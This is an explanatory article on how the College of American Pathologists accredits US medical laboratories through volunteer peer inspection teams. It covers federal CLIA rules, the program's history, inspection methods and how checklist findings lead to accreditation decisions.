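# Peer inspection in the College of American Pathologists' laboratory accreditation program

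## Medical laboratories, their US regulation and the College of American Pathologists

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is a US professional society of physicians that also accredits medical laboratories, which means that it inspects them and certifies that they meet its standards. Every two years a team visits each laboratory and checks it against a long list of requirements. Most team members are volunteers who run or work in other accredited laboratories, and teams from other laboratories will inspect theirs in turn. US law accepts the team's judgement in place of a routine government inspection.

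### What laboratories do and how they cause harm

A clinical laboratory examines specimens from the human body, such as blood, urine or a piece of tissue, to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. The physicians who specialise in this work are called pathologists. Anatomic pathologists study tissue and cells, usually under a microscope, and tell the surgeon whether a lump is cancer. Clinical pathologists oversee the tests that measure substances in the blood or identify bacteria. Medical technologists do most of the testing. They prepare specimens, keep the analysers calibrated and check results before releasing them.

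A physician who receives a potassium level or a biopsy report usually cannot tell whether it is wrong, and treats the patient according to it. *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists the consequences of errors as improper treatment, needless mental and physical anguish, and higher costs. In a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer, someone looks for abnormal cells on a slide. Missing them lets a treatable disease keep growing, while reporting them where there are none leads to unnecessary procedures for a healthy woman. A badly calibrated analyser can affect many more patients, because it can shift every result that a laboratory reports until somebody notices.

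How often medical laboratories make errors has long been disputed. The pathologist F. William Sunderman and his colleagues compared hospital laboratories in Philadelphia and found that the results of common tests varied widely. The College of American Pathologists' *In Further Pursuit of Excellence* (2021), the second of the society's two official histories, attributes this variation to poor equipment and a shortage of analysts, who were also badly trained. In the mid-1960s, federal and New York State officials alleged that a quarter of US laboratory tests were inaccurate. CAP replied with its own data from 1966, in which 95 percent of testing was "medically useful". The two figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because an inaccurate result can still lead a physician to the right treatment, but CAP was not a neutral source.

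### The federal rules

Congress's first law on laboratory quality, passed in 1967, covered laboratories that received specimens across state lines. Errors in Pap smears later helped bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which cover practically every US laboratory that tests human specimens for health reasons. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, enforces CLIA.

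How closely a laboratory is regulated depends on the tests it performs. Regulators call a test "waived" if it is so simple that the risk of a wrong result is insignificant, and many waived tests are sold for home use. In December 2005, 81 percent of the roughly 193,000 US laboratories performed only waived tests or brief microscope examinations during a patient's visit, and they faced no routine inspection. The other 36,000 or so performed tests of moderate or high complexity, and CLIA requires that each of these laboratories be inspected every two years. Inspectors check whether the staff are qualified, whether the laboratory runs regular controls on its equipment, whether it finds and fixes its own problems, and whether its records allow a specimen to be traced from the order to the report.

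A laboratory can largely choose who inspects it. By default, a state agency does so under contract to CMS, applying the CLIA rules directly. New York and Washington run their own programs under a federal exemption. The other option is a private, nonprofit accreditor approved by CMS, and CMS (2025) listed seven. The three largest are CAP, COLA and the Joint Commission, which also accredits whole hospitals. CMS's *Number of CLIA Certificate of Accreditation Laboratories by Accreditation Organization* (2023) lists 6,427 laboratories for CAP, 6,144 for COLA and 1,909 for the Joint Commission. COLA mostly inspects laboratories in physicians' offices, whereas CAP and the Joint Commission mostly inspect those in hospitals. CAP's share of the nation's testing is therefore probably larger than its share of laboratories.

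CLIA has two levels of requirements, and of deficiencies. A "condition" is a broad requirement that generally contains one or more narrower "standards". The condition on proficiency testing, for example, contains a standard on enrolling in a testing program and another on handling the samples properly. Breaking a single standard is a standard-level deficiency and usually not serious. Inspectors cite a condition-level deficiency when a problem is serious or systemic. A problem is serious if it harms, or could harm, the accuracy and reliability of patients' results, so inspectors don't have to show that a patient received a wrong result. In the 2004 data that GAO analysed, state agencies had cited condition-level deficiencies at 6.3 percent of the laboratories they inspected. CMS also judges private accreditors through validation surveys, in which government inspectors revisit a sample of accredited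 laboratories and look for condition-level deficiencies that the accreditor missed.

A laboratory with a deficiency must submit a plan for correcting it. For condition-level deficiencies, CMS can also impose fines, monitor the laboratory on site, limit its testing, end its Medicare payments or even revoke its federal certificate. Unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory first gets a grace period to correct the problem. GAO found that CMS rarely imposed any of these sanctions, even on laboratories with the same serious deficiency at two consecutive inspections.

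Inspections take place every two years and examine a laboratory's procedures more than its results. Proficiency testing checks the results between inspections. Three times a year the laboratory buys samples of unknown content from an approved provider, tests them along with its patients' specimens and sends the results back to be graded. It may not send the samples to another laboratory to check its results. Under the CLIA rules each round normally has five samples per substance, and the pass mark for most substances is 80 percent. An unsatisfactory score in two consecutive rounds, or in two out of three, counts as a failure.

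Proficiency testing is useful for comparing laboratories because it is the same for all of them, whoever inspects them. GAO found that between 1999 and 2003 the share of hospital laboratories with a proficiency testing failure rose from 4.1 to 6.8 percent among those CAP inspected, and from 6.6 to 7.8 percent among those the Joint Commission inspected. GAO concluded only that quality at hospital laboratories may not have improved. CAP also has a commercial stake in proficiency testing, since it sells the tests and had more than 29,000 subscribing laboratories by 1996.

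### A professional society turns inspector

CAP's founders were concerned first with pathologists' status and pay, rather than with inspecting laboratories, as Wagner, Carson and colleagues (1997) acknowledge in the society's first official history, *In Pursuit of Excellence*. Hospital pathologists worked largely in basements and quarrelled with administrators over pay, and the American Medical Association did not recognise their work as the practice of medicine until 1943. In December 1946 about 140 of them met in Chicago and formed CAP. Its constitution included the aims of high standards in pathology and of improving "the economic aspects" of the practice. Its first bylaws allowed the Board of Governors to set standards for hospital laboratories and issue certificates to those that met them.

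CAP has kept both roles. It opened a Washington office in 1970 and in 1992 set up a political action committee, which raises money from members for political purposes. The combination has drawn antitrust scrutiny. In the 1960s the US Department of Justice accused CAP of breaking competition law, and CAP settled without admitting the allegations. By CAP's account, the settlement barred it and its members from restricting who owned a laboratory, boycotting any laboratory or fixing fees, but left CAP free to adopt "reasonable and non-discriminatory" standards for accreditation. So the government had already considered the danger that pathologists might use their society against competitors, and it still let them set standards.

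The certificates promised in the bylaws took more than fifteen years to appear. In 1955 the Board decided that evaluating laboratories was not CAP's business and abolished its committee for that work. Members kept returning to the idea, and in May 1961 a planning committee called for a study of voluntary inspection and accreditation as a way to avoid "compulsory statutes and regulations which are sooner or later bound to result". A second committee drew up the plan that year, and the Board approved it in February 1962. Any hospital or private laboratory could apply, but each would have to be inspected, whatever its reputation. Accreditation would last three years, which CAP cut to two in 1973. A commission of a chair and ten regional commissioners would run the program.

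The commissioners' own ten laboratories were the first to be inspected. Once these had passed, the commissioners could pick other volunteer pathologists as inspectors. By the autumn of 1963, 222 laboratories had applied and 55 had won approval. The first certificate went in January 1964 to a laboratory in Birmingham, Alabama, whose director was the commissioner for the Gulf region. In 1965 another commissioner, Dennis Dorsey, wrote the first checklist so that inspectors would apply the standards more uniformly.

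CAP's circumstances largely explain why it used colleagues rather than hired staff as inspectors. It had members in laboratories all over the country but no inspectorate, and it launched the program from its own resources, with an initial fee of $100. Hospital organisations opposed the program because they thought they already had enough inspections. The program's purpose also favoured peer inspection. If the aim was for pathologists to show that they could regulate themselves before Congress did it for them, pathologists had to do the inspecting.

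### From voluntary certificate to legal standing

Congress introduced federal licensing for laboratories anyway, in 1967, but laboratories accredited through CAP's new program could apply for exemption if CAP's standards were at least as strict as the government's. Federal officials decided in 1969 that they were. In 1979 the Joint Commission stopped inspecting CAP-accredited laboratories in the hospitals it accredited.

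CLIA made federal approval more important to CAP by extending federal oversight to many more laboratories. CAP objected to much of the draft rules, but in June 1991 its Board voted to seek approval as an accreditor, provided the program could keep its basic principles. The government agreed to an arrangement that kept the volunteer inspectors. The Health Care Financing Administration (now CMS) announced the approval, effective 9 February 1995, in its notice *CLIA Program; Approval of the College of American Pathologists* (1995).

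To win approval, CAP had to show that its requirements, taken as a whole, were at least as stringent as CLIA's conditions, that its inspectors were qualified, and that it had the staff and money for the work. It agreed to tell the government within 30 days whenever a laboratory lost its accreditation, and within 10 days of finding a deficiency that put patients in immediate jeopardy. In return, the law treats a CAP-accredited laboratory as meeting CLIA's requirements. State inspectors do not visit it routinely, though they may come to investigate a complaint or to check CAP's work.

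This gave volunteer inspectors' findings greater consequences. In 1964, a laboratory that failed its inspection was denied a certificate it did not need. Since 1995, a laboratory that does badly enough in an inspection can lose the accreditation on which its federal certificate rests, and without that certificate it generally cannot collect payment from Medicare. Wagner and colleagues also record that in 1993 CAP's Board adopted a recommendation that laboratories be required to supply inspection teams in order to stay accredited.

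CMS last renewed CAP's approval in 2021. According to CMS's *CLIA Program; Announcement of the Re-Approval of the College of American Pathologists* (2021), the approval runs to 26 March 2027, which is six years, the longest term the regulations allow. If CMS finds systemic problems before then in how CAP monitors or inspects laboratories, it may put CAP on probation for up to a year and revoke its authority if the problems persist.

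### The program today

CAP had 4,059 accredited laboratories at the start of 1988 and more than 6,100 by 2002 (Rabinovitch, 2002, *The College of American Pathologists laboratory accreditation program*). The College of American Pathologists' *Laboratory Accreditation Manual* (2023) lists more than 8,000, over 600 of them outside the United States, and in August 2026 CAP announced that it had passed 8,500 (College of American Pathologists, 2026). The last two totals are well above the federal count of 6,427. Laboratories abroad account for part of the gap. Laboratories in New York may account for some of the rest, since that state inspects them itself whether or not CAP has accredited them.

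Volunteers both govern the program and carry out its inspections. Below the Board of Governors, the Council on Accreditation sets policy and coordinates nine committees. One of these, the Accreditation Committee, is responsible for keeping accreditation decisions objective and consistent, and another handles complaints. Regional commissioners, who are also CAP members, each oversee a group of laboratories and review the inspection findings, with help from state commissioners. Paid staff at the headquarters in Northfield, Illinois, manage daily operations. They include a few full-time inspectors, who conduct only certain inspections.

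CAP describes its programs as the only ones that use teams of practising laboratory professionals in every laboratory discipline. State agencies and the other accreditors also tend to send people with a laboratory background, and GAO described the typical inspector across all these organisations as a former or current laboratory worker. The CAP volunteer differs in having a current job in another laboratory. The volunteer knows the methods and instruments from daily use, but inspects only occasionally, may work for a competitor of the laboratory under inspection, and belongs to a profession whose members inspect one another. Employees of the state or of an accreditor inspect for a living and have no laboratory of their own to protect. These differences raise the question of what patients and the public gain and lose when the inspector is a colleague. Rival AI developers whose staff test each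 other's models have to weigh much the same considerations.

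## How inspectors are chosen and what they do in the laboratory

### The duty to supply a team

If a commissioner asks, a laboratory that wants CAP accreditation must supply a trained team to inspect another laboratory at least once in each two-year cycle. The team must be comparable in size and scope to the one that its own inspection requires. Beaumont's *Terms of Accreditation* (2020), in which a group of Michigan hospitals sets out CAP's conditions for its own staff, lists this duty alongside basic ones such as taking part in proficiency testing. Accreditation depends on meeting all of these conditions, so a laboratory that refused to supply a team would risk losing its own accreditation.

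The duty to send out inspection teams provides most of the program's labour. With more than 8,000 laboratories on a two-year cycle, CAP has to arrange over 4,000 inspections a year. If every laboratory sends out one team per cycle, about as large as the one it receives, the supply of inspectors grows with the number of laboratories. In practice the exchange is less even, because neighbouring laboratories under the same owner can share a team and CAP's own staff inspect some small laboratories. CAP calls the model reciprocal, but a laboratory's obligation is to the program rather than to the colleagues who inspected it, and CAP decides where its team goes.

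The College of American Pathologists (CAP) assigns a team leader from one laboratory to inspect another after screening for known conflicts of interest, distance, and the size and complexity of both laboratories, according to its 2023 manual. It can do this up to 15 months before the inspected laboratory's anniversary date, when its two-year accreditation runs out. A state commissioner checks the proposed match. The leader then receives a letter, confirms the assignment and reports any conflict. CAP also gives the laboratory the leader's name and institution in advance, and the laboratory can object.

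Matching by size and complexity spares the pathologist of a small community hospital from judging a university laboratory with hundreds of unfamiliar tests. It may also mean that laboratories with similar budgets and habits tend to inspect one another.

### The leader and the team

The team leader should be a peer of the laboratory director, by which CAP means someone of similar status, in a similar type of practice and at a hospital or laboratory of similar size. The leader is typically a board-certified pathologist (a physician who has passed the specialty's examinations) who has already served on several inspections as a team member. A scientist who is not a pathologist can lead the inspection of a laboratory that pathologists don't usually direct, such as one that studies chromosomes. If a pathologist does direct the laboratory, such a scientist can lead only if the director agrees beforehand.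 Insisting on similar rank makes some sense because the leader usually has to assess how well the director is doing the job, and a director would probably accept that judgement more readily from an equal.

The team leader recruits the other inspectors. CAP sends the leader a packet containing the laboratory's list of tests and instruments, the findings of its last inspection and a recommended number of "inspector days", which depends on the kinds and volume of testing. Ten inspector days could mean ten people for one day or five people for two. A smaller team on a longer visit can work better when one supervisor runs several sites and cannot be at all of them at once.

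Because the leader's laboratory must provide the inspection team, most recruits are likely to be the leader's own colleagues. In its current guidance for inspectors, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) urges leaders to encourage their staff to train and join, and it invites anyone who works in a CAP-accredited laboratory to apply. It prefers experienced technologists who have supervised others, but it also accepts residents, who are physicians training in pathology, partly because they learn from seeing how another laboratory works. If the leader's colleagues lack some expertise, CAP can supply names from its database. One person often covers two related areas, such as blood counts and urine tests, and a single generalist may be enough for a laboratory that offers very few kinds of test.

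In five fields CAP requires a specialty inspector, whom one of its scientific committees must approve:

- cytogenetics, the study of chromosomes
- molecular pathology, which tests DNA and RNA
- clinical biochemical genetics, which looks for inherited disorders of metabolism
- histocompatibility, the matching of transplant donors and recipients
- flow cytometry, which uses lasers to count and classify cells

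A leader who wants to bring a specialist from outside CAP's list must get that person approved first, because general laboratory experience does not make someone a peer in every field. For example, a technologist who runs a chemistry analyser every day would struggle to tell whether a genetics laboratory had properly validated a new sequencing test.

Every leader and team member must now complete CAP-approved training before inspecting. Most do so through online courses, one for leaders and one for members, which CAP updates every year to match the checklists. The courses have learners make decisions in realistic situations, adapt to what each learner needs to practise, and count towards continuing education requirements. Some live events also satisfy the training requirement. In its 2023 manual, CAP encourages people who have already trained to review the relevant parts of the updated courses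 but does not require it. Inspectors are also supposed to start preparing several weeks ahead, using the packet.

CAP books the inspectors' travel and reimburses their expenses up to set limits, but the volunteers or, more likely, the laboratories that release them bear the cost of the working days. A team leader who wants more inspectors than CAP recommends must explain why and get approval in advance, or the extra inspectors may have to pay their own expenses. CAP promises an answer within two business days. The rule keeps costs down, but a leader who expects trouble at a laboratory has to argue for a larger team before visiting. According to the College of American Pathologists' *Guide to CAP Accreditation* (2025), laboratories outside the United States must buy each inspector a business-class return ticket for intercontinental travel, while CAP covers hotels, meals and local transport.

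### How much warning the laboratory gets

A laboratory knows roughly when to expect its next team because routine reinspections take place in the 90 days before the anniversary date, and it can rule out particular days in advance. The amount of notice it gets of the actual day has changed. Under the 2023 manual, most routine reinspections were unannounced, and the team leader telephoned one hour before arriving so that the laboratory could deal with security.

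The one-hour notice rule was already changing when the manual was published. In May 2023, as the US public health emergency over COVID-19 ended, the College of American Pathologists announced that one hour's notice would apply only to laboratories affiliated with institutions accredited by the Joint Commission. An agreement between the two accreditors required the one-hour notice for those laboratories. Other laboratories under the CLIA rules would get two weeks' notice.

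CAP then asked the Joint Commission to relax the agreement, and the Joint Commission did so on 30 May 2025 (CAP, *Lab Inspection Notification Policy Reached by CAP, The Joint Commission*, 2025). CAP's president, Donald Karcher, said that notice gives laboratories time to arrange staffing "while maintaining inspection integrity". Since 3 June 2025, laboratories in hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission have also been able to receive up to 14 days' notice (CAP, *News and Updates for Laboratories*), the most CMS allows. CAP still arrives unannounced when it is investigating a complaint or following up earlier noncompliance.

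With two weeks' notice, a laboratory can throw out expired supplies, rehearse its staff and put its best people on shift, so inspectors now probably see less of an ordinary day. Notice helps much less with a fault that has built up over two years, because a laboratory cannot honestly produce a temperature reading that nobody took. Laboratories also had some warning of "unannounced" inspections under the old rule, since they knew the three months in which the inspection could happen and the team leader was allowed to call ahead to discuss logistics.

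CAP has long announced some inspections in advance. A new applicant agrees on a date with the team leader, normally within six months of applying. Laboratories abroad also know the date of every routine inspection, as do those in CAP's separate programs for forensic drug testing, fertility laboratories and collections of research specimens.

CAP now encourages more contact before the visit. For a complex laboratory, the team leader and the laboratory's director may hold a planning call three to four months before the anniversary date to estimate how long each checklist will take and identify the expertise the team needs. The laboratory can also have the team read some of its documents during the two weeks before the visit. CAP tells inspectors to expect this reading to take as long as it would on site, so doing it early should leave more of the visit for watching people work, but it doesn't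 reduce the total time volunteers spend.

### Reading, watching and asking

The team usually arrives at about 8 a.m. The leader presents a letter from CAP, introduces the inspectors and asks for a short tour. The inspectors then go to their assigned sections, each with one or more checklists of numbered requirements. CAP has already removed the requirements for tests that the laboratory does not perform. If an inspector finds a test that the laboratory never declared, the team must call CAP, which decides whether the team can inspect it and can send the missing checklist within the day.

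CAP groups related checklist requirements and gives inspectors instructions for each group under four headings: read, observe, ask and discover. It advises them against working through a checklist line by line. When reading, an inspector might study the laboratory's log of errors and accidents rather than only confirm that it exists. When observing, they might watch somebody draw blood and note any departure from the written procedure. Questions should be open-ended, such as "What would you do if ...?", so that staff have to explain the work in their own words. To discover more, the inspector picks one or two areas to examine in depth, for instance by tracing a specimen through the laboratory. Inspectors can also choose an instrument and ask the staff to teach them how to run it.

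The College of American Pathologists wants inspectors to spend more time at the bench than in a room reading documents, and to keep inspecting while someone fetches the records they have asked for. A laboratory can buy or copy an excellent procedure manual, but the manual protects patients only if people follow it on a busy shift.

The records still matter, because they cover the two years since the last inspection. Nobody could read them all in a day, so inspectors select some from the beginning, middle and end of the period. They concentrate on the tests that the laboratory performs most and least often, on common problem areas, and on results that matter most to patients. Inspectors can identify likely problems from the laboratory's incident reports and from the packet, which lists every proficiency testing score below 100 percent from the last six rounds. For each such score, the inspector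 checks that the laboratory investigated promptly and that staff had treated the proficiency testing samples like those of patients, without testing them twice to be safe. The inspector can also use the list of earlier deficiencies to check whether the laboratory has fixed them. If a record reveals a problem, the inspector looks at similar records for other tests.

Because inspectors check only a sample of records, a laboratory with faulty records can still get a clean report. If 5 percent of its control records are faulty and an inspector pulls 20 at random, the chance that all 20 look fine is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. Inspectors should find more faults by choosing records where trouble is likely, which is one reason the packet is important. Yet each inspector signs a statement that the team has evaluated every relevant requirement. For many requirements, that can only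 mean that the inspector looked at some of the evidence and found it satisfactory.

Inspectors also review the laboratory's self-inspection. In the year between visits, each laboratory must inspect itself using CAP's materials and correct any problems it finds. Laboratories used to send CAP a form confirming that they had done this. Since October 2025, they have to send the form only if CAP requests it, and otherwise keep the records for the next inspection team. So in most cases, the inspection team will be the first outsiders to check whether the self-inspection took place.

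### Deciding what counts as a fault

Many findings are borderline. A refrigerator log may be complete except for a few weekends, or a supervisor may have signed most but not all of the monthly reviews. CAP acknowledges that it relies on inspectors' judgement "more than any other attribute" and that judgement is the hardest to standardise. It tells inspectors to ask whether the gap could affect test accuracy, patient care or staff safety, whether staff knew about it, and whether anyone took corrective action. If weekend temperatures are repeatedly missing and nobody responded, the inspector must cite a deficiency. The report should state how many records the inspector reviewed and how many failed, so that CAP can judge the laboratory's remedy.

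Because inspectors work in laboratories themselves, they can be tempted to treat their own laboratory's way of doing things as the correct one. CAP warns them against this, since there is often more than one way to meet a requirement. If the inspector and the laboratory read a requirement differently, they can settle it during the visit in a three-way call with CAP's technical staff. Any deficiency they agree on stays on the record even if the laboratory corrects it before the team leaves.

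CAP makes some effort to measure how consistently volunteers apply its rules. It adds a staff inspector to a small number of randomly selected inspections. The staff inspector watches the team, inspects 20 requirements independently and then compares results with the volunteers. CAP tells the team leader beforehand, so the team may inspect better than it usually does.

### One blood specimen, from order to report

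Tracing a specimen shows how inspectors use these methods together. For example, an inspector might pick a potassium test for a patient on a hospital ward. The College of American Pathologists' *Laboratory General Checklist*, in a version with 2013 revisions, instructs inspectors to follow a specimen from the order to the final report and to compare practice with the written procedures. Starting with the order is useful because most diagnostic errors can occur before the test itself, according to the *Essential Steps of the Preanalytic System Infographic* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The details of collection and labelling below follow the 2013 checklist, and the current edition may word them differently.

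1. **The order.** The inspector checks that the request contains what the laboratory needs. The University of Washington's *Clinical Pathology Test Order Forms* lists the patient's name, sex, birth date and unique number, the type of specimen, the time of collection, the ordering physician and the address for the results. If a physician added the test by word of mouth, there should be written confirmation within 30 days.

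2. **The patient's identity.** On the ward, the inspector watches the phlebotomist, the person who draws the blood. The phlebotomist must check at least two identifiers, such as the name and hospital number on the patient's wristband, and where practical ask patients to identify themselves. A room number is not acceptable, presumably because patients change rooms.

3. **The blood draw.** The inspector looks at whether the phlebotomist uses the right tube and follows the collection manual. The tubes must be within their expiry date and properly stored, and the laboratory must have a record of training the phlebotomist.

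4. **The label.** The tube needs two identifiers, and the phlebotomist must attach the label at the time of collection. Leaving it until later invites a mix-up between patients. If anyone has corrected a label, the inspector asks for the record of the correction and the policy that allowed it.

5. **Transport and receipt.** The inspector follows the tube to the laboratory and watches the staff log it in under the correct patient. Time and temperature matter on the way. Potassium leaks out of blood cells as they stand, so a tube that waits too long can make a healthy patient look ill. The inspector can compare the times on the record with the laboratory's own limits.

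6. **The analysis.** At the analyser, the inspector checks that day's results for the control samples, whose values the laboratory already knows, together with the calibration and maintenance records and the expiry dates of the chemicals. Further questions concern the operator, and whether the laboratory has assessed that person's competence. If the laboratory recently scored below 100 percent for potassium in proficiency testing, the inspector asks what it did about it.

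7. **The result.** The inspector finds out who reviews results before release and checks that the report gives an appropriate normal range. A dangerously high or low potassium needs urgent attention, so there should be a record that the laboratory notified whoever was caring for the patient. The inspector can then open the patient's medical record and see whether the result arrived there correctly, including any later revision.

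The exercise crosses several departments and checklists. It can expose a fault between two steps that each look fine on paper, such as tubes that leave the ward on time and then sit in a collection box for an hour. But it covers only one specimen, and the people handling it know an inspector is watching. Inspectors therefore usually then check the laboratory's records to see whether what they watched is typical.

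### Interviews with the people in charge

While the other team members inspect their sections, the team leader interviews the laboratory director, a hospital administrator and a physician who represents the medical staff. CAP suggests 15 to 20 minutes for each interview. The interviews help the leader, or another member qualified to lead, complete a separate checklist on the director's performance. If an interviewee is away, the leader should try to hold the interview by telephone. The leader must report any interview that does not take place.

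The leader needs to find out whether the director runs the laboratory. Directors can delegate much of the work, and some are on site only part of the time, so a director's signature on a policy is weak evidence of involvement. The leader asks directors about their activities and any problems the inspection might help solve, such as cramped workspace or a shortage of staff. Technologists and administrators can confirm or contradict the answers.

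The administrator can say whether the director has enough authority and whether the laboratory meets the hospital's needs. The physician knows how useful the service is, including whether results arrive in time and whether pathologists help to solve problems. Neither is neutral, but both may reveal problems that don't appear in the laboratory's records. In most hospitals, fifteen minutes is probably long enough to learn of an open conflict but too short to investigate it.

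Part of the interview with the administrator is public relations. CAP asks the leader to explain the program's goals and thank the hospital for choosing CAP as its accreditor. The leader, a volunteer, thus represents a business to its customer while inspecting for a federally approved body. Several rules are meant to stop inspectors from using a visit for commercial gain, including one that bars the leader from discussing the laboratory's finances or contracts.

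### The private meeting and the summation conference

Before presenting its findings, the team meets alone for 30 to 60 minutes. Members compare notes so that they do not record the same fault as a deficiency in one section and a recommendation in another. The laboratory may ignore a recommendation. CAP forbids inspectors to give one instead of a deficiency when the laboratory has failed to meet a requirement.

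The meeting is also the team's best chance to notice a systemic problem, because an inspector working alone in one section could not see it. One missing equipment check in the chemistry section may be a lapse, but if inspectors in three other sections found the same gap, the laboratory's whole quality management system may be failing. The leader must then consider citing the director as well, for not fulfilling the responsibilities of the role.

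The visit ends with the summation conference, a meeting with the director, senior laboratory staff and, where possible, the administrator and a representative of the physicians. It is often held at the end of the working day so that more people can attend. Each inspector describes the deficiencies in one area, mentions what the staff did well and answers questions. None of the deficiencies should be a surprise, because inspectors are supposed to discuss them with the section supervisors during the inspection. If there are many deficiencies, the team can give its recommendations only in writing. It may also explain how other laboratories have solved the same problems.

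CAP suggests that the team leader tell the audience that the main aim is "not to find deficiencies" but to help the laboratory confirm that its processes work. The leader should also say roughly how many requirements the team used, to put the number of deficiencies in perspective. Ten deficiencies sound less alarming out of a thousand requirements, although one of the ten could still endanger patients.

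The director and the leader sign the report, and the laboratory keeps a copy of the deficiencies and recommendations. In confidential comments sent only to CAP, the leader gives an opinion of the laboratory's quality, says whether it seems able to stay in compliance until the next visit, and notes any unresolved disagreement. Because the laboratory does not see these comments, the leader can be blunt in them while staying courteous in front of the director's superiors, but the laboratory cannot respond to them.

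### When the usual team does not come

Small or limited laboratories can choose to be inspected by CAP employees. This option typically suits hospitals with no more than 150 beds that perform only basic tests, and branch laboratories more than 15 miles or 30 minutes' drive from the main one. CAP maintains that this is still peer review because the inspectors are medical technologists who have performed and supervised laboratory testing. That uses the term loosely, since these inspectors no longer work in a laboratory that another team will inspect.

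Hospital networks can ask for a system inspection, in which one team inspects all their laboratories over several days. The network must have at least two full-service laboratories under common ownership, all within three hours' drive of a central site. CAP also expects each laboratory to meet at least six of eight criteria for close integration, such as a single management team and shared policies. It charges an application fee and a yearly system fee on top of the usual accreditation fees.

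The team comes from another laboratory system of similar size. According to the College of American Pathologists' *System Inspection Option FAQs*, a system of five to seven laboratories typically needs 10 to 12 inspectors for three to four days. That works out to six or seven inspector days per laboratory if the low figures are paired with each other and the high figures with each other. The team usually begins with a large document review at the main site and then spreads out to the others. Inspectors do not review shared policies again at each site. Where possible, the same person covers a given subject at every site, which makes it easier to spot a laboratory that has departed from the common procedure.

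A CAP staff specialist joins the volunteers on these inspections, adding thorough knowledge of the inspection process to the volunteers' knowledge of current laboratory work. The specialists have an average of 30 years' experience in laboratory medicine and management. They plan the visit with the network, inspect with their own checklist and help the leader interpret requirements consistently across sites. Once every laboratory has had its summation conference, the team holds another for the whole network, and the specialist helps prepare the presentation. CAP passes on part of the cost of this arrangement through the system fee.

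Networks also benefit from having to inspect less often. The College of American Pathologists' *System Inspection Option* says a network will have to assemble only one team every 18 to 24 months, whereas separate inspections could require several. That team will be large, though, and may have to travel across the country to inspect a network of similar size.

The 2023 manual also allows virtual inspections, by video and shared documents, for laboratories in good standing seeking reaccreditation. A laboratory can combine virtual and on-site inspection. Video saves travel but cannot replace everything inspectors do in person. To protect privacy, CAP says that cameras should not show areas where patients receive care, and tells inspectors to discuss those areas with staff instead. In the potassium example, a virtual inspector could check the phlebotomist's training record and question the technologist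 at the analyser, but would have to rely on someone else's account of what happened at the bedside. CAP's current guidance for inspectors describes in-person visits, with documents reviewed beforehand if the laboratory wishes, and does not mention virtual inspections.

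## How checklist findings become an accreditation decision

The visiting inspectors give the laboratory a list of deficiencies, but they do not decide whether it is accredited. CAP's technical staff, a regional commissioner and finally the Accreditation Committee make that decision from the file, without visiting the laboratory themselves. They will probably never learn of a fault that the inspectors did not record.

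### The checklists

The College of American Pathologists counted about 2,800 requirements in 21 checklists in its 2023 manual. Lab Manager's *CAP Releases 2017 Laboratory Accreditation Checklists with Detailed Requirements* (2017) put the total at about 3,000. The 2025 edition still has 21 checklists, according to the College's *CAP Accreditation Checklists* (2025).

Three of the checklists apply to every laboratory in the main program. The All Common checklist covers what all sections share, such as proficiency testing, procedure manuals and instrument maintenance. Laboratory General covers the whole organisation, including computers, safety and staff qualifications. The team leader uses the third, Director Assessment, to judge the laboratory director. Most of the others cover a single discipline, such as microbiology or transfusion medicine. A laboratory that runs a few basic tests in several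 disciplines can use the Limited Service checklist, a shorter selection from the other checklists.

CAP usually revises the checklists once a year, drawing on more than 30 scientific committees of volunteer experts and on suggestions from inspectors and laboratories. A Checklists Committee keeps the requirements practical and at least as strict as the law, and CMS approves the checklists annually. Stephen Sarewitz, a former chair of the Checklists Committee, told Newitt (2025) that many changes clarify a requirement that laboratories had misunderstood or are meant to prevent a common deficiency. Others follow changes in medicine. For example, when CAP released the 2025 edition in December 2025, it announced a new Phase II requirement on specimens that patients collect themselves.

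In 2007 the College of American Pathologists still wrote its checklist requirements as questions, with boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable". Each requirement is now a statement that must be true of the laboratory.

Checklist revisions can also loosen the rules. In November 2025, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) dropped a requirement for some laboratory directors to have 20 hours of continuing education in their duties. The requirement came from a federal rule that took effect in December 2024, but CMS had since announced flexible enforcement. CAP could have kept the requirement, but it followed CMS and changed the checklists mid-edition.

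Inspectors normally use the checklist edition that a laboratory received when it reapplied, even if CAP has published a newer one since. Reapplication starts seven months before the anniversary date, so inspectors can use different editions at two laboratories in the same week.

CAP uses a laboratory's own list of its tests and methods, called the activity menu, to decide which requirements to leave out of its checklists, so the inspection team depends on the laboratory to tell it what to inspect. If a laboratory replaces a simple instrument with a more complex one and does not update its menu, its checklist may lack requirements that should apply. An inaccurate menu is itself a deficiency, and Sarewitz told Newitt that it is among the ten most cited every year.

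### The parts of a requirement

Requirement COM.01700 covers what a laboratory does after a bad result in proficiency testing. The College of American Pathologists' *2025 CAP Top 10 Most Common Checklist Deficiencies* (2026) reprints its text. "COM" stands for the All Common checklist, and the five digits identify the requirement within it. In the checklist, a short header gives the requirement's subject, with the phase beside it. The phase is CAP's grade of how serious a breach could be.

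The declarative statement comes next and sets out the requirement itself. In COM.01700, the laboratory director or a designee must evaluate results on an ongoing basis and take appropriate corrective action for each unacceptable one. The statement covers proficiency testing and "alternative performance assessment", a check that COM.01500 requires laboratories to make twice a year on any test for which CAP does not require proficiency testing.

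Notes are as binding as the statements they follow, except where CAP words them as advice. Under this requirement's note, the laboratory must investigate each unacceptable result in a timely manner. CAP "recommends, but does not require" that it also look into acceptable results that show a bias or a trend. If a laboratory's five potassium results were all slightly too high but within the limits, an inspector could suggest finding out why, but could not cite the laboratory under COM.01700 for not doing so.

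Under "evidence of compliance", CAP suggests how the laboratory can prove that it meets the requirement. For COM.01700, the evidence is records of the director's review and of each investigation. For COM.01500, it is a list of the tests that need alternative assessment "AND" the records of those assessments. CAP capitalizes "AND" to warn that one item may not be enough. The list, for example, doesn't show that the laboratory did the assessments.

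Even a requirement this detailed leaves a lot to the inspector. Laboratories had asked how long an investigation could take, but Sarewitz told Newitt that the committee, after long discussion, could not set a period because too much depends on the circumstances. The committee wrote instead that the time should be appropriate for working out any effect on patients' results. He added, "That's a judgment the inspector will have to make." Three weeks might be reasonable for a test run twice a month, but a faulty potassium method could affect hundreds of patients in that time.

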